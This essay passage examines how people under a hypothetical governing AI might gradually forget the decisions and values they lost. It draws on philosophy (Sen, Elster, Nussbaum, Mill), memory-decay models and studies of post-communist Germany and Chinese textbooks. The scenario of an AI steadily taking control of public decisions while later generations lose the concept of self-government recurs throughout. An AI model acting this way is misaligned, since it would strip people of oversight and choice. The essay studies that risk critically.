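Yes-or-no data may make a gradual change look more sudden. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact* (2025) reports that people in experiments thought climate change had more impact when they saw yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than when they saw a continuous measure such as mean temperature. Modelling and follow-up experiments suggested that yes-or-no data create an illusion of an abrupt shift. A town could publish whether its residents voted on anything that year, alongside the percentage of decisions they made. This might alert people sooner, though the experiments were about climate and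 the abrupt shift people perceived was not real.

### Longer lives and a fixed record

If people lived to 120, they would still first notice the loss at 52, but 68% of adults would be past that age, and the oldest would have seen 39% of decisions go. With adults spread evenly by age, those who notice become a majority once people live to only about 85, so it would be a mistake to read much into the earlier figure of 46%. Longer lives would also help in Song and colleagues' simulation, where the baseline stretches with the lifespan, but they would make no difference if people's baselines covered only the last eight years.

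Unlike an elder's account, a written record doesn't have to be retold. If every generation adopted the founders' figure of 1,000 decisions as its baseline, people would believe in the full loss, which is 63% after 200 years. If the record supplied only a tenth of each generation's baseline, the present supplied the rest, and elders supplied nothing, people would believe in a loss of 15% after 200 years and 39% after 400, and the figure would keep rising towards the full loss. After 200 years, their estimate would be slightly closer to the true loss than if elders supplied half of the baseline.

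This holds only if people go on consulting the record and giving it weight, and Soga and Gaston warn that information about past conditions often has a limited and short-lived effect. The record also has to use a fixed standard, which the Chinese chronicles did not. According to an entry from October 1746, the Tao River had risen more than in previous years. A reader today can tell that the flood was unusual for someone alive in 1746, but not how high the water came. An entry saying "Residents were consulted less than usual" would be just as little use to a citizen 200 years later. She would learn more from the number of votes held and what they decided.

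### What the model leaves out

People in the model watch the erosion and do nothing about it. In Schumacher and Zou's model, by contrast, each young generation chooses how much of its wages to spend on cleaning up, based on the pollution it perceives. Under a wide range of assumptions, shifting perceptions make pollution and wealth fluctuate instead of changing smoothly, and some generations leave the next one worse off. A society that could still take decisions back from its AI might go through similar fluctuations.

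*Individual Decision-Making in Coupled Agent-Environment Systems* (Peterson, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 900 people on a grid who choose between climate-friendly and harmful actions. In some settings, the environment collapsed when people predicted their neighbours' behaviour from a short memory and recovered when they used a longer one. When people's preferences adapted faster, the collapse mostly disappeared. The simulation does not include successive generations and was not fitted to data, so it is at best a hint that the length of people's memory can affect whether the environment collapses once they respond to what they see.

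The model also gives every decision equal weight. An AI that took over a thousand decisions about bus timetables but left people their elections would score worse than one that took over the elections and left the timetables alone. Using a single 15% threshold for everyone is also crude, since a town clerk would notice the end of town meetings long before someone who had never been to one.

The model's largest omission is that people may change their minds about whether these decisions matter. It holds the value of a decision constant for 400 years and tracks only how much people know about the loss. With $w = 0.8$, people eventually believe that the AI has taken over half of the decisions that used to be theirs, and they might be glad of it. Some would have forgotten why anyone wanted to vote on a road, while others might understand the reasons and still prefer a free evening. The formulas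 treat both groups the same.

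## When the thing that changes is a value, what counts as a loss?

A biologist can say that there were more cod in 1900 than in 2020, and roughly how many more, whatever fishers in either year thought normal. Somebody could also count the decisions people make for themselves, but later generations may disagree with earlier ones about how much those decisions are worth. The founders' great-grandchildren may therefore have lost a great deal by the founders' standard and nothing by their own.

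The contrast with ecology is a matter of degree. Counting cod doesn't prove that a sea full of cod is better than a sea full of jellyfish, but fisheries scientists can mostly ignore this because people wanted fish in both 1900 and 2020.

Economists met the problem when they tried to compare living standards in different years. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, discusses a rule from his predecessor A. C. Pigou, by which a person's real income has risen if he wants the things he has gained more than the things he has lost. Pigou applied the rule only to someone whose tastes stay fixed. Sen then shows that a comparison can go wrong even if people at both times rank the two lives in the same order. With invented numbers for satisfaction, his case looks like this:

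| | Earlier life | Later life |
|---|---|---|
| With the earlier tastes | 8 | 9 |
| With the later tastes | 5 | 6 |

People at both times would choose the later life, but their satisfaction was 8 when they lived the earlier life and is only 6 now that they live the later one. The change is an improvement if we judge by which life people would choose, but a decline if we judge by how satisfied they are. If the new tastes also reverse the ranking, people at the two times disagree even about which life to choose.

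### Three depths of forgetting

Consider a resident born long after the AI's rule put an end to town meetings about roads.

She may not know that such meetings ever took place. One sentence in a history book would be enough to tell her. If she reads it and says she would like to vote on roads too, all she lacked was information.

Or she may know about the meetings and not see the point of them. She takes them for a slow and inaccurate way of finding the cheapest route, which the AI does better. Nobody has told her that a man about to lose his orchard could make his neighbours look at him while they voted, or that people on the losing side put up with the road because they had had their say. She needs somebody to explain what else the meetings did, because more facts about roads will not help her.

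People forget a value most completely when they lose the concept itself. Suppose "decide" has come to mean "find the best answer", because that is what the AI does whenever it decides something. A resident reads in old minutes that the town decided on the longer road, although everyone knew it would cost more. She concludes that the town miscalculated. It does not occur to her that the town could have had the right to choose, even badly, and any explanation that relies on this idea will puzzle her too.

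In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Indian women in similar situations, except that they had never had what they lacked. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had known no other way to live and apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity from the local authorities. They may have wanted clean water all along without knowing they could get it, in which case information alone would explain the change. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She knew that the beatings were bad, but not that they violated a right. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay, and she did not see this as wrong at all.

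Nussbaum concludes that such women have to first see their situation as bad, and then see themselves as citizens with a right to something better. Vasanti did both, and now teaches other women about their rights. Her case shows that an adult can acquire a missing concept, but she lived in a country where plenty of other people already had it. If a whole society had lost a concept, its members would have to reconstruct it from whatever their ancestors left behind.

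Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) opens with a thought experiment about that kind of reconstruction (much of it appears in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*). After a series of environmental disasters, the public turns on science. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a political movement abolishes science teaching. Later generations try to revive science, but they have only fragments, such as descriptions of experiments without the theories that explained them. Children learn the periodic table by heart. In his retelling, *A Book in Progress Part 18* (2012), the writer Kenan Malik stresses that nobody realizes they don't understand the science.

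MacIntyre believes that something like this has happened to morality, and that people still use moral words after losing most of the understanding that went with them. The thought experiment cannot establish that this happened, and other philosophers dispute it, but it does show how a vocabulary could outlast the practice that gave it meaning. The AI's notices might still begin "The town has decided" two centuries after the last vote, and a survey that only tested whether people knew the word "decided" would miss the loss.

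MacIntyre claims to have discovered a catastrophe that everyone else missed. He argues that historians would not recognise it because academic history began after it and inherited the assumptions it left behind. He may be right, but a loss that historians cannot see is hard to distinguish from one that never happened. Anyone who claims that people under a governing AI have lost a concept will face the same difficulty, and will need definite evidence, such as old minutes that residents consistently misread.

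The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) describes a loss that people remembered very well. The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, lived by hunting buffalo and fought their neighbours for territory until they settled on a reservation in the 1880s. In old age, their chief Plenty Coups told his biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". He had in fact gone on to farm and to defend Crow land in Washington, but Lear suggests he may have meant that nothing could count any longer as an event in a Crow life. A warrior used to plant his coup-stick in battle to mark a line from which he would not retreat. After the battles stopped, a man could still own a coup-stick and explain its purpose, but he could no longer use it for that purpose.

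The three depths therefore need not come in order. A woman who had spoken at fifty town meetings could remember them all and know why they mattered, yet have nowhere left to speak. Lear also credits Plenty Coups with the hope that the Crow would find a good way to live that none of them could yet describe. If that hope was reasonable, people who have lost a way of life do not have to judge what comes next only by what they lost.

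### Wanting only what is available

Governments often find out whether people have lost something by asking them or watching what they choose. The philosopher Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, asks why anyone should rely on such evidence if people adjust their wants to what they can get. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Judged by his preferences, he loses nothing without the grapes, but he has those preferences only because the grapes were out of reach. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. They form without the person noticing, and nobody needs to manipulate him. The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt completely and whatever anyone does will satisfy them. A governing AI that aimed to satisfy such people would have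 no reason to choose one policy over another. The same problem arises in formal work on AI systems that change their users' preferences.

People also change their minds because they have learned something. Elster separates this from adaptation by asking whether the change reverses when the circumstances do. A farm labourer who prefers the countryside might move to the city and come to prefer the city. If he would prefer the countryside again after moving back, he just gets used to wherever he is. If he would keep missing the city, he has probably learned something about it.

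A town could try this by bringing back its meetings for ten years and then stopping them again. If the residents came to like the meetings and kept asking for them afterwards, that would be some evidence that they had learned what they were missing. If they lost interest as soon as the meetings stopped, we could learn little from either their liking for the meetings or their indifference before the trial. Elster favours letting people try alternatives without committing themselves, though he thinks that people who kept switching would end up better informed but with less character.

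Elster tentatively offers another sign of adaptation. Losing an option may reasonably make someone indifferent between things she used to rank, but it should not reverse her ranking. A resident who preferred a vote to a consultation, and a consultation to a notice, might stop caring about the difference once votes were gone. If she now preferred the notice to the vote, he would suspect that her preferences had adapted. She might instead have discovered that she likes free evenings, and the reversal alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

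These tests suit the first generation under the AI better than its descendants, who never wanted what was given up. Nussbaum points out that Elster's definition covers only desires that a person once had and gave up, whereas Sen also includes people who have been used to going without since childhood. In his lecture, Sen argues that deprived people often lack the courage to want what luckier people routinely want. Their desires are therefore a poor guide to what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection".

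Nussbaum retells one of Sen's examples, a 1944 health survey from an area near Calcutta, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their own health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. A doctor could have examined the widows to find out how ill they were, but there is no such examination for people who say they have all the freedom they need.

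But adapting to circumstances is often sensible. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be a great opera singer, and she thinks people are usually better off for dropping ambitions like this. She considers Jayamma's case different because Jayamma had a right to fair treatment. So we need a theory of what people are entitled to before we can say which adjustments are bad. Nussbaum's theory is a list of central capabilities, things every person should be able to do whether or not they choose to, such as taking part in political decisions.

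This would date the loss of the town meeting. Residents who stayed home while they could still go and vote had not lost the capability. They lost part of it when the vote became a consultation and the rest when the consultation became a notice, even if by then nobody had attended for years. The model's count of decisions would miss this, because a vote that nobody bothers to cast counts the same as one that nobody is allowed to cast.

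Critics often accuse feminists who use such lists of telling other women what to want. Part of Nussbaum's answer is that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. That is reasonable, but the governing AI could say the same of its citizens, who are happy with their roads and would not choose to go back to town meetings. Nussbaum's conclusion therefore depends mostly on her list, and people who reject the list will not accept the conclusion.

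In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader criticises how others use the idea of adaptive preferences. Many people who seem to have adapted know what they are missing and have settled for the best they could get, so Khader does not treat adaptation as a general failure to think for oneself. She asks whether a preference conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, whether bad conditions produced it, and whether the person would be likely to change it under better ones. She thinks outsiders should find this out by talking to the people concerned. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad.

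Both arguments would protect a mother who skips the meeting to put her children to bed. She has weighed the meeting against their bedtime, and an official who called her preferences deformed would be insulting her. But if a resident has lost the concept of a choice that belongs to the town, her own appraisal helps less, because she can't weigh her preference against something she can't conceive of.

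### Asking people who have known both

John Stuart Mill proposed a way to compare two kinds of pleasure without a list of entitlements. In *Utilitarianism*, he says the better pleasure is the one decidedly preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both. If these judges disagree, the majority decides. A satisfied fool may think himself better off than a dissatisfied Socrates, but the fool knows only his own side of the question.

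In the first decades of the AI's rule, a researcher could run this test. Many residents would have both voted at meetings and lived with the AI's roads, and they could say which they preferred, though their memories might be unreliable. A lifetime later, nobody who had experienced both would be left to ask. The great-grandchildren would be like Mill's fool, who knows only his own side of the question, but so were the founders, who knew nothing of life after 200 years of AI rule.

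When change is slow, each generation is competent to judge only its own part of it. Even if every generation prefers what it got to what it had before, the last state can be much worse than the first. Elster mentions an example of this from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which there are two goods, such as leisure and a say in public decisions, and people always want more of whichever they have less of.

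| Step | Leisure | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

At the start people are short of leisure. The first step gives them more of it, so they approve, even though they lose two-thirds of their say in decisions. Now they have too little say, so they also approve of the second step, which gives them more but takes away two-thirds of their leisure. Every two steps halve both, so after ten steps about 3% of each is left. Everyone who lived through a step experienced life before and after it and preferred life after.

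Elster uses the sequence to describe someone obsessed with novelty, and real people may be more sensible. Anyone who compared the start with step 2 would see less of both goods at step 2, without having to decide how much leisure a vote is worth. Sen calls this dominance: one life is better than another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else valuable. So it helps to compare states that are further apart than a single generation can remember. But people must first agree on which things are valuable, and residents who no longer had the concept of having a say would compare only leisure.

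*Utilitarianism* contains a reason to doubt that a town could produce new judges by reviving the meetings. Mill argues that the capacity for nobler feelings is fragile and dies if people's work and company don't exercise it. They then take to lesser pleasures because they can no longer enjoy anything else. The first revived meetings would probably go badly. Nobody would know how to chair them, speakers would go on too long, and the residents might soon vote to abolish them again. But they would have tried only a bad imitation of what their ancestors had, so Mill's test would need a much longer trial than most towns would tolerate.

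Mill also sets aside the moral qualities and consequences of the two pleasures when he asks which is better. A favourable verdict could therefore show that voting on roads makes life more enjoyable, but not that the town has a right to vote.

### Which earlier state should be the baseline?

Ecologists have long argued about what to compare a damaged place with. Stoddard and colleagues (2006), in *Setting Expectations for the Ecological Condition of Streams*, found that scientists used the term "reference condition" to mean a stream's condition at some past date, the condition of streams with hardly any human disturbance, the condition of the least disturbed streams left in a region, or the best condition that good management could now achieve. In farming country, these standards can differ widely. The least disturbed streams are easy to find and measure, but if the whole region gets worse,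 the standard based on them falls too.

For a society governed by AI, the most obvious baseline is the last year before the AI took over, because it has a definite date and would probably be well documented. But coming last would not make that year a good standard. People might already have lost a good deal by then, and the year would have its own wrongs. Suppose an AI had taken over Britain and its colonies in 1800, with that year as its baseline. Planters in Jamaica legally owned other people, and a married woman in England had hardly any property of her own. Measured against 1800, the abolition of slavery would look like a loss of property rights.

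The designers could not simply have left out the wrongs of 1800, because people at the time disagreed about what they were. Asking everyone affected would not have solved this either. Nussbaum quotes Mill's *The Subjection of Women*, which argues that men wanted women to be willing slaves rather than forced ones, and used the whole of women's education to make them so. Many of the women asked would already have adapted their wants to their position. There is no reason to think the present is the first period without such wrongs, and they may be just as hard for people living now to see.

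A baseline drawn from a range of past societies would depend less on a single year. Forest ecologists often work this way because fire, drought and insects make every year different. They estimate how much a forest varied over several centuries and check whether it now falls outside that range. Historians could do something similar for public decisions, and would probably find that societies whose residents decided nothing about their roads, work or medical treatment were very unusual.

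However, conditions outside the historical range can be good. A world in which no country permits slavery is outside it, because slavery was legal somewhere for most of recorded history. So is a world in which nearly all children survive to adulthood. The range would also include many tyrannies, so an AI that governed like a moderately bad king would stay well within it.

Some people would accept most of that range. In Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, which paraphrases a series of conversations about AI and changing values, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, or those of most other past civilisations. This responds to the worry that different values must be terrible ones, but he is judging the civilisation as a whole, and somebody near the bottom of it might judge it differently.

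The remaining candidate for a baseline is what people would endorse on reflection if they were well informed and not afraid. Judged against this baseline, something can be wrong even if everyone accepted it at the time. Mowshowitz expects that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most modern values, and gives the abolition of slavery as an example. The economist Robin Hanson replies that they might reject other changes: people no longer worship the old gods, talk back to authority, have less respect for their elders, and care more about romance than about duty to family. Hanson also believes that argument seldom changes people's values, and that people instead go along with changes in the world. If so, people have simply got used to many of the values they think they reached by reflection.

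In another of the conversations, with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson asks how abstractly people should describe what they want to keep. Someone might accept the loss of a song as long as people still like hip hop, the loss of hip hop as long as people still like music, or even the loss of music as long as people enjoy something similarly complex and skilful. He knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value, even if they are not sure how to describe it.

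The town meeting has the same problem. Residents might want to preserve the meeting itself, or voting in any form, or some control over their surroundings, or just good roads and a pleasant life. If they want only good roads and a pleasant life, the AI has preserved everything. If the AI or the people who built it chose how to describe what residents want to preserve, then for nearly any loss they could pick a description under which nothing was lost.

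Agreement would not settle whether a change in values is a loss, either. Jürgen Habermas hoped that free public discussion could bring people to agree about the common good. Elster objects that people may agree because they dislike standing alone, even when nobody is forcing them, so one has to look at how they came to agree. People reflecting on their values therefore need a dated record. It is a bad standard of what is right, but it is good evidence of what people used to do and want, and without it they will have only the present to consider.

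### Prophets of loss who were right

In October 2025 Algon, a writer on the internet forum LessWrong, argued that people who predicted a loss in the past were often right by their own values, even though later generations judge the change worthwhile. An early example comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects to the invention of writing because it will make people forgetful. The king had a point, since few readers of Plato today can recite a book of Homer, but hardly any of them would give up reading to get that memory back.

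One response is that later generations' approval of the change counts for very little, because the change helped shape them. A devout American of 1700 would probably be appalled by a secular United States, but most people living there do not miss the religious life he would mourn.

Elster gives an example of this, based on the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people before it preferred their own way of life to an industrial one, and people after it preferred the industrial one. If we know only how each group ranks the two ways of life, we can't choose between them. If we could also measure satisfaction, we might find that it had fallen, because industry raised people's wants faster than it met them. Elster imagines people saying "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", though they would now be miserable without them. A utilitarian who added up satisfaction would then have to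 say that the change was for the worse.

Elster rejects that verdict. He thinks industrialization freed people from wanting too little, and that this gain in autonomy could outweigh the lost satisfaction. Under the governing AI, people instead decide less and perhaps feel more content, so Elster's reasoning would favour the prophets of loss. But it depends on valuing autonomy above contentment in such cases, and the great-grandchildren might do the opposite.

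Later generations may have learned something their ancestors could not know. The king in Plato's story had never lived in a literate society, so by Mill's test he was no better qualified to compare oral and literate societies than a modern reader who has never learned an epic by heart. His values had a history too, since he had presumably adapted to a world without books.

People do not approve of everything they grow up with. Many who have never known a world without nuclear weapons wish that nobody had invented them, and some young people say the same about social media. Because growing up with something does not guarantee approval of it, the fact that people like living with writing is at least weak evidence that writing was worth it.

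People's approval of a past change in values is weak evidence that nothing was lost, and how weak depends partly on which changes are still around to be judged. A society ruined by its new values would leave few descendants, so the changes that people now approve of are mostly ones that a society could survive. A governing AI might remove that check. If it kept everyone fed, housed and safe regardless of what they valued, a society could drift much further than any past society without collapsing, and its members' approval would be even weaker evidence.

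A baseline can show that something has changed, but not that the change was bad. Suppose a historian graphed the number of decisions that English husbands could legally make for their wives, starting in 1850. The line would fall a long way, and old men in several generations could truthfully have said that a husband's word used to count for more. To decide whether that was a loss, we have to ask what the power was for and who lived under it. We have to ask the same questions about the town meeting, and also whether everyone in the town had a vote.

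## What happened to populations that grew up without memory of an earlier order?

Near the end of book VII of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates explains how philosophers could found the ideal city. They would send everyone over the age of ten out to the country, keep the children, and raise them in the philosophers' habits and laws. In the model's terms, removing the adults would immediately cut the transmission weight to zero. Socrates says the city would become happy soonest and most easily this way, because the parents' habits would not have affected the children.

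Scholars disagree about how seriously Plato meant the proposal. But in book III of the Republic, too, he counts on children believing what their parents would not. Socrates wants the citizens to think that they were formed inside the earth, with gold, silver or baser metal in their souls to mark their rank. He and his companion Glaucon have no hope of persuading the first generation, only its sons and their descendants. Plato trusted the founders' laws, so he saw the forgetting as an advantage. Any ruler equally sure of its own values would have the same reason to want older ones forgotten.

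The sixteenth-century French judge Étienne de La Boétie described the same process as a misfortune. In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he says that people at first submit to a tyrant because he forces them to, but that later generations "obey without regret". Born into servitude, they know no other condition and take their own to be natural. He compares them to people born during a polar night, who would hardly long for a sun they had never seen.

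La Boétie does not think that everyone forgets. Even the most careless heir, he says, sometimes checks his father's account books to see that he is getting everything he is due. He also thinks that a few people with good minds and some education would want liberty even if it had vanished from the earth, because they would invent it. (Scholars still argue about who wrote the essay, according to Liberty Fund's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, partly because it seems inconsistent with La Boétie's career as an officer of the state.) Plato and La Boétie were both guessing, but there is better evidence from the twentieth century, most of it from dictatorships.

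### East and West Germans after 1990

Germans lived under one political system until 1945, under two until 1990, and have lived under one since. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated this as an experiment on how a regime affects people's political preferences. They used a large household survey that asked people in 1997 and 2002 whether the state, private forces or a mixture of the two should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care.

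Despite forty-five years under an intrusive state, East Germans in 1997 were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state to be responsible, depending on the question. This was partly because they were poorer and had more to gain from the state, but most of the difference remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for income, work and education. Some of it may be adaptive preference, since people who had never had private pensions or insurance had little reason to want them.

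The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. This fits poorly with the idea that people judge everything by the world of their youth, because many of the oldest East Germans had grown up before the communist state existed. Years of exposure to communism seem to have mattered more. But the order they remembered from childhood was mostly Nazi dictatorship and war, so it may not have given them much of a standard to defend.

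Around three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most likely to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if this alone explained the gap between East and West Germans' views of the state, individuals' views should have kept that gap open after 1990, but it shrank. They calculated that it would almost completely disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept shrinking at the same pace. About a third of the change would come from old people dying and young people coming of age, and two-thirds from individuals changing their minds.

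Convergence slowed after 2002. By 2017, when the survey included the same questions again, individual East Germans had hardly moved any closer to West Germans, and most of the remaining convergence came from younger people replacing older ones. At the pace of those fifteen years, the two groups would agree about unemployment by 2025 but would need another 98 years to agree about illness and 208 to agree about people who need care. These long forecasts are not meant literally, since they extrapolate from changes too small to distinguish from no change at all, but they do show how unreliable it is to extrapolate linearly from two early surveys.

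By 2017 the survey also included about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived under communism. Those with at least one East German parent wanted more from the state on all five questions, although the difference was statistically clear only for families and, more weakly, for old age. Being born in the East made no detectable difference, though a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed in so small a group. Parents had evidently passed on a desire for more state support that the surrounding society no longer taught.

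Within a single lifetime, a regime can change what people think a government is for, so residents who are used to an AI choosing their treatments might come to see that as its proper job. But families also hand down political attitudes after the conditions that produced them have gone, and citizens who valued their votes might pass that attitude on for a while. The survey measured what people wanted, not what they knew about the past, so it can't supply a value for the transmission weight.

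### What schools can change

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, openly intended to shape pupils' beliefs. Provinces adopted them in different years and only for the incoming class, so pupils in the same province who started a year apart could study quite different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had studied the new books with those who had studied the old ones, allowing for lasting differences between provinces and between year groups.

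Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were modest, at about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. The researchers estimated that, among students who would not otherwise have held the view the government wanted, the books persuaded a median of 8% across all the questions, and more than 20% on over a quarter of them. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting.

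Other lessons did not have their intended effect. Students' sense of national identity and their political activity did not change significantly, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth.

The result on democracy is the most relevant to a loss of concepts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, which described how citizens could vote for village heads and local representatives. The new books also taught that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party. Students who had used them knew more about China's elections than earlier students and rated China as more democratic, but were warier of letting ordinary people decide. A government can evidently teach people more facts about voting while narrowing their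 idea of what voting is for, and a test of their knowledge would not detect the narrowing.

Peking University students aren't typical, and fewer than one in five answered the online survey. When the team recruited another 347 students in their dormitories, the estimated effects were in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. The students also had sources other than their textbooks. Many thought of their campus as liberal, and they knew that the Party had shaped the textbooks. In a separate experiment, though, uncensored internet access by itself did little to change what students in Beijing read. The survey took place within a few years of the students' lessons, so it's unknown whether the effect lasts into middle age.

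German schools have had the opposite task of keeping pupils from forgetting a dictatorship their parents lived under. When researchers at the Free University of Berlin questioned nearly 2,400 Berlin pupils in the 2000s, fewer than one in five said they knew much about East Germany. The proportion was about the same in eastern and western Berlin, although many pupils in the east must have had parents who had been East German citizens.

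Klaus Schroeder's team at the same university asked pupils about Nazi Germany, East Germany, and West Germany before and after reunification for *Später Sieg der Diktaturen?* ("Late victory of the dictatorships?", 2012). A release from the German science news service idw reports that pupils who knew little were more likely to think the Nazi state or East Germany was a democracy. Pupils in the eastern states knew more on average and learned more from lessons on the subject, with scores rising by 11.5 points in Thuringia, in the east, and by 5.9 in North Rhine-Westphalia, in the west.

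A pupil who can't tell a dictatorship from a democracy has no bad baseline to compare the present with, and this may matter as much as having no good one. Someone who has never heard what life was like without free elections has less reason to worry when free elections start to disappear. General ability could partly explain the link between ignorance and error, since pupils who do badly in history may also find the concept of democracy hard. But lessons did raise scores, so teaching can correct at least some of the ignorance.

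Parents do not always help their children understand the earlier order. A study of school visits to a memorial site, published by the Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten, the foundation that runs Saxony's memorials, found that the pupils' picture of East Germany came largely from family stories. The visits moved them and led to discussions afterwards, but most still thought of East Germany in terms of everyday life and did not connect it with the dictatorship. A grandmother can talk truthfully about her first job and holidays by the Baltic, and her grandchildren may still learn nothing about the secret police. The model's transmission weight does not distinguish between stories about everyday life and stories about repression.

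### How long memory lasts when nobody looks after it

In *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity* (1995), the Egyptologist Jan Assmann distinguishes two kinds of social memory. People pass on communicative memory in ordinary conversation, without specialists or ceremony. It reaches back at most 80 to 100 years, or three to four generations, and this limit moves forward as old people die. Cultural memory can last for thousands of years, but only if people maintain it through texts, monuments and festivals, usually with priests, teachers or archivists in charge.

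One of Assmann's examples is the biblical book of Deuteronomy, which addresses people who have wandered in the desert for forty years and are about to enter a country with plenty of food. Their children will have no reason to remember the desert. So Moses tells them to teach the law to their children, talk about it at home and on the road, write it on their doorposts, and have it read aloud to the whole people every seven years. Whoever wrote this understood that comfort can make people forget, and did not expect a written text alone to prevent it.

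Candia, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2019) turned the same distinction into mathematics in *The universal decay of collective memory and attention*. In their model, attention to something starts in communicative memory, $u$. Some of it fades at a rate $p$, and some passes into cultural memory, $v$, at a rate $r$. Cultural memory fades at its own, slower rate $q$:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -(p+r)\,u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = r\,u - q\,v$$

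If all the attention starts in conversation, the share left after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = \frac{(p-q)\,e^{-(p+r)t} + r\,e^{-qt}}{p+r-q}$$

This curve drops steeply, then levels off into a long tail. Candia and colleagues found that it described citations of scientific papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies, better than earlier models. The steep phase lasted about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies.

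Invented rates show what the records do. Let $p$ be 9% a year, $r$ 1% and $q$ 0.5%, and compare a society that keeps records with one where nothing passes into cultural memory:

| Years | Attention left, with records | Attention left, without records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 25 | 17% | 11% |
| 50 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 6% | about 0.01% |

A town that stopped keeping minutes and celebrating the anniversary of its charter would notice almost no difference after ten years, because people would still be talking about what had happened. By the time the difference became obvious, most of those who could have supplied the missing history from memory would be dead.

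The analogy has limits. An old song loses attention partly because people prefer new ones, and a right does not compete with newer rights in the same way. Looking at something online is also much less than caring about it. The two time scales measure different things as well. Assmann gives the longest time that conversation can carry a memory, whereas Candia and colleagues measure how soon most of the attention has gone.

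### A hatred that lasted six centuries

Some attitudes have lasted far longer than word of mouth could have preserved any memory of their origin. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns blamed the Jews and murdered them, while other towns with Jewish residents had no massacres. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, compared how the two groups of towns behaved almost 600 years later. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in the towns with plague massacres. These towns also gave the Nazi party more votes in 1928, deported more of their Jewish residents after 1933, and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

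Many of these towns expelled their Jews and had no Jewish residents for much of the time in between, yet the hatred persisted. It also outlasted knowledge of the event, since very few Germans in 1928 can have known what their town did in 1349. This is evidence that a local culture can keep a value, in this case an appalling one, without a remembered baseline.

Neighboring towns resemble each other in many ways, and the economist Morgan Kelly warned in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that this can make links between the distant past and the present look stronger than they are. Voigtländer and Voth compared towns with others nearby and still found a link. Persistence was also weaker in cities with a lot of long-distance trade or rapid immigration, as one would expect if people had passed the attitude down locally.

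In some places an institution passed a story down through the generations. Townspeople in Deggendorf, in Bavaria, killed their Jewish neighbours in 1338, and a legend grew up that the victims had desecrated communion wafers. The town's church drew pilgrims every year in honour of the legend's supposed miracle until the bishop ended the pilgrimage in 1992. A child could learn the story by asking what the autumn feast was for, even if no one in her family remembered anything.

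### What survived Soviet rule, and what didn't

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940 and, after a German occupation, held it from 1944 until 1991. Estonians had held national song festivals since 1869. The Soviet authorities kept the festivals but filled them with songs about Lenin and the friendship of peoples. In 1960 the crowd sang "Mu isamaa on minu arm" ("My fatherland is my love"), which officials had left off the programme, and in 1988 mass singing became part of the movement for independence. In western Ukraine, the Soviet authorities abolished the Greek Catholic Church in 1946 and transferred its parishes to the Russian Orthodox Church. Greek Catholic priests held services in private homes and forests until their church became legal again in 1989.

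In *The Great Divide* (2006), the political scientists Keith Darden and Anna Grzymala-Busse studied why voters quickly rejected Communist parties in some places but not others. They found that it mattered whether most people had learned to read before or after the Communists came to power. Where schools had already taught a whole generation a national history, parents and grandparents could give children a different account from the official one. In Soviet Central Asia, most families first learned to read in Soviet schools, so they had no earlier national history from school to pass down.

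If this explanation is right, it is fairly encouraging, because a population that handed power to an AI today would be literate and would already have learned its political history at school. But places that built schools early were also richer and had often belonged to different empires, so it is hard to separate the effect of the schools from other influences.

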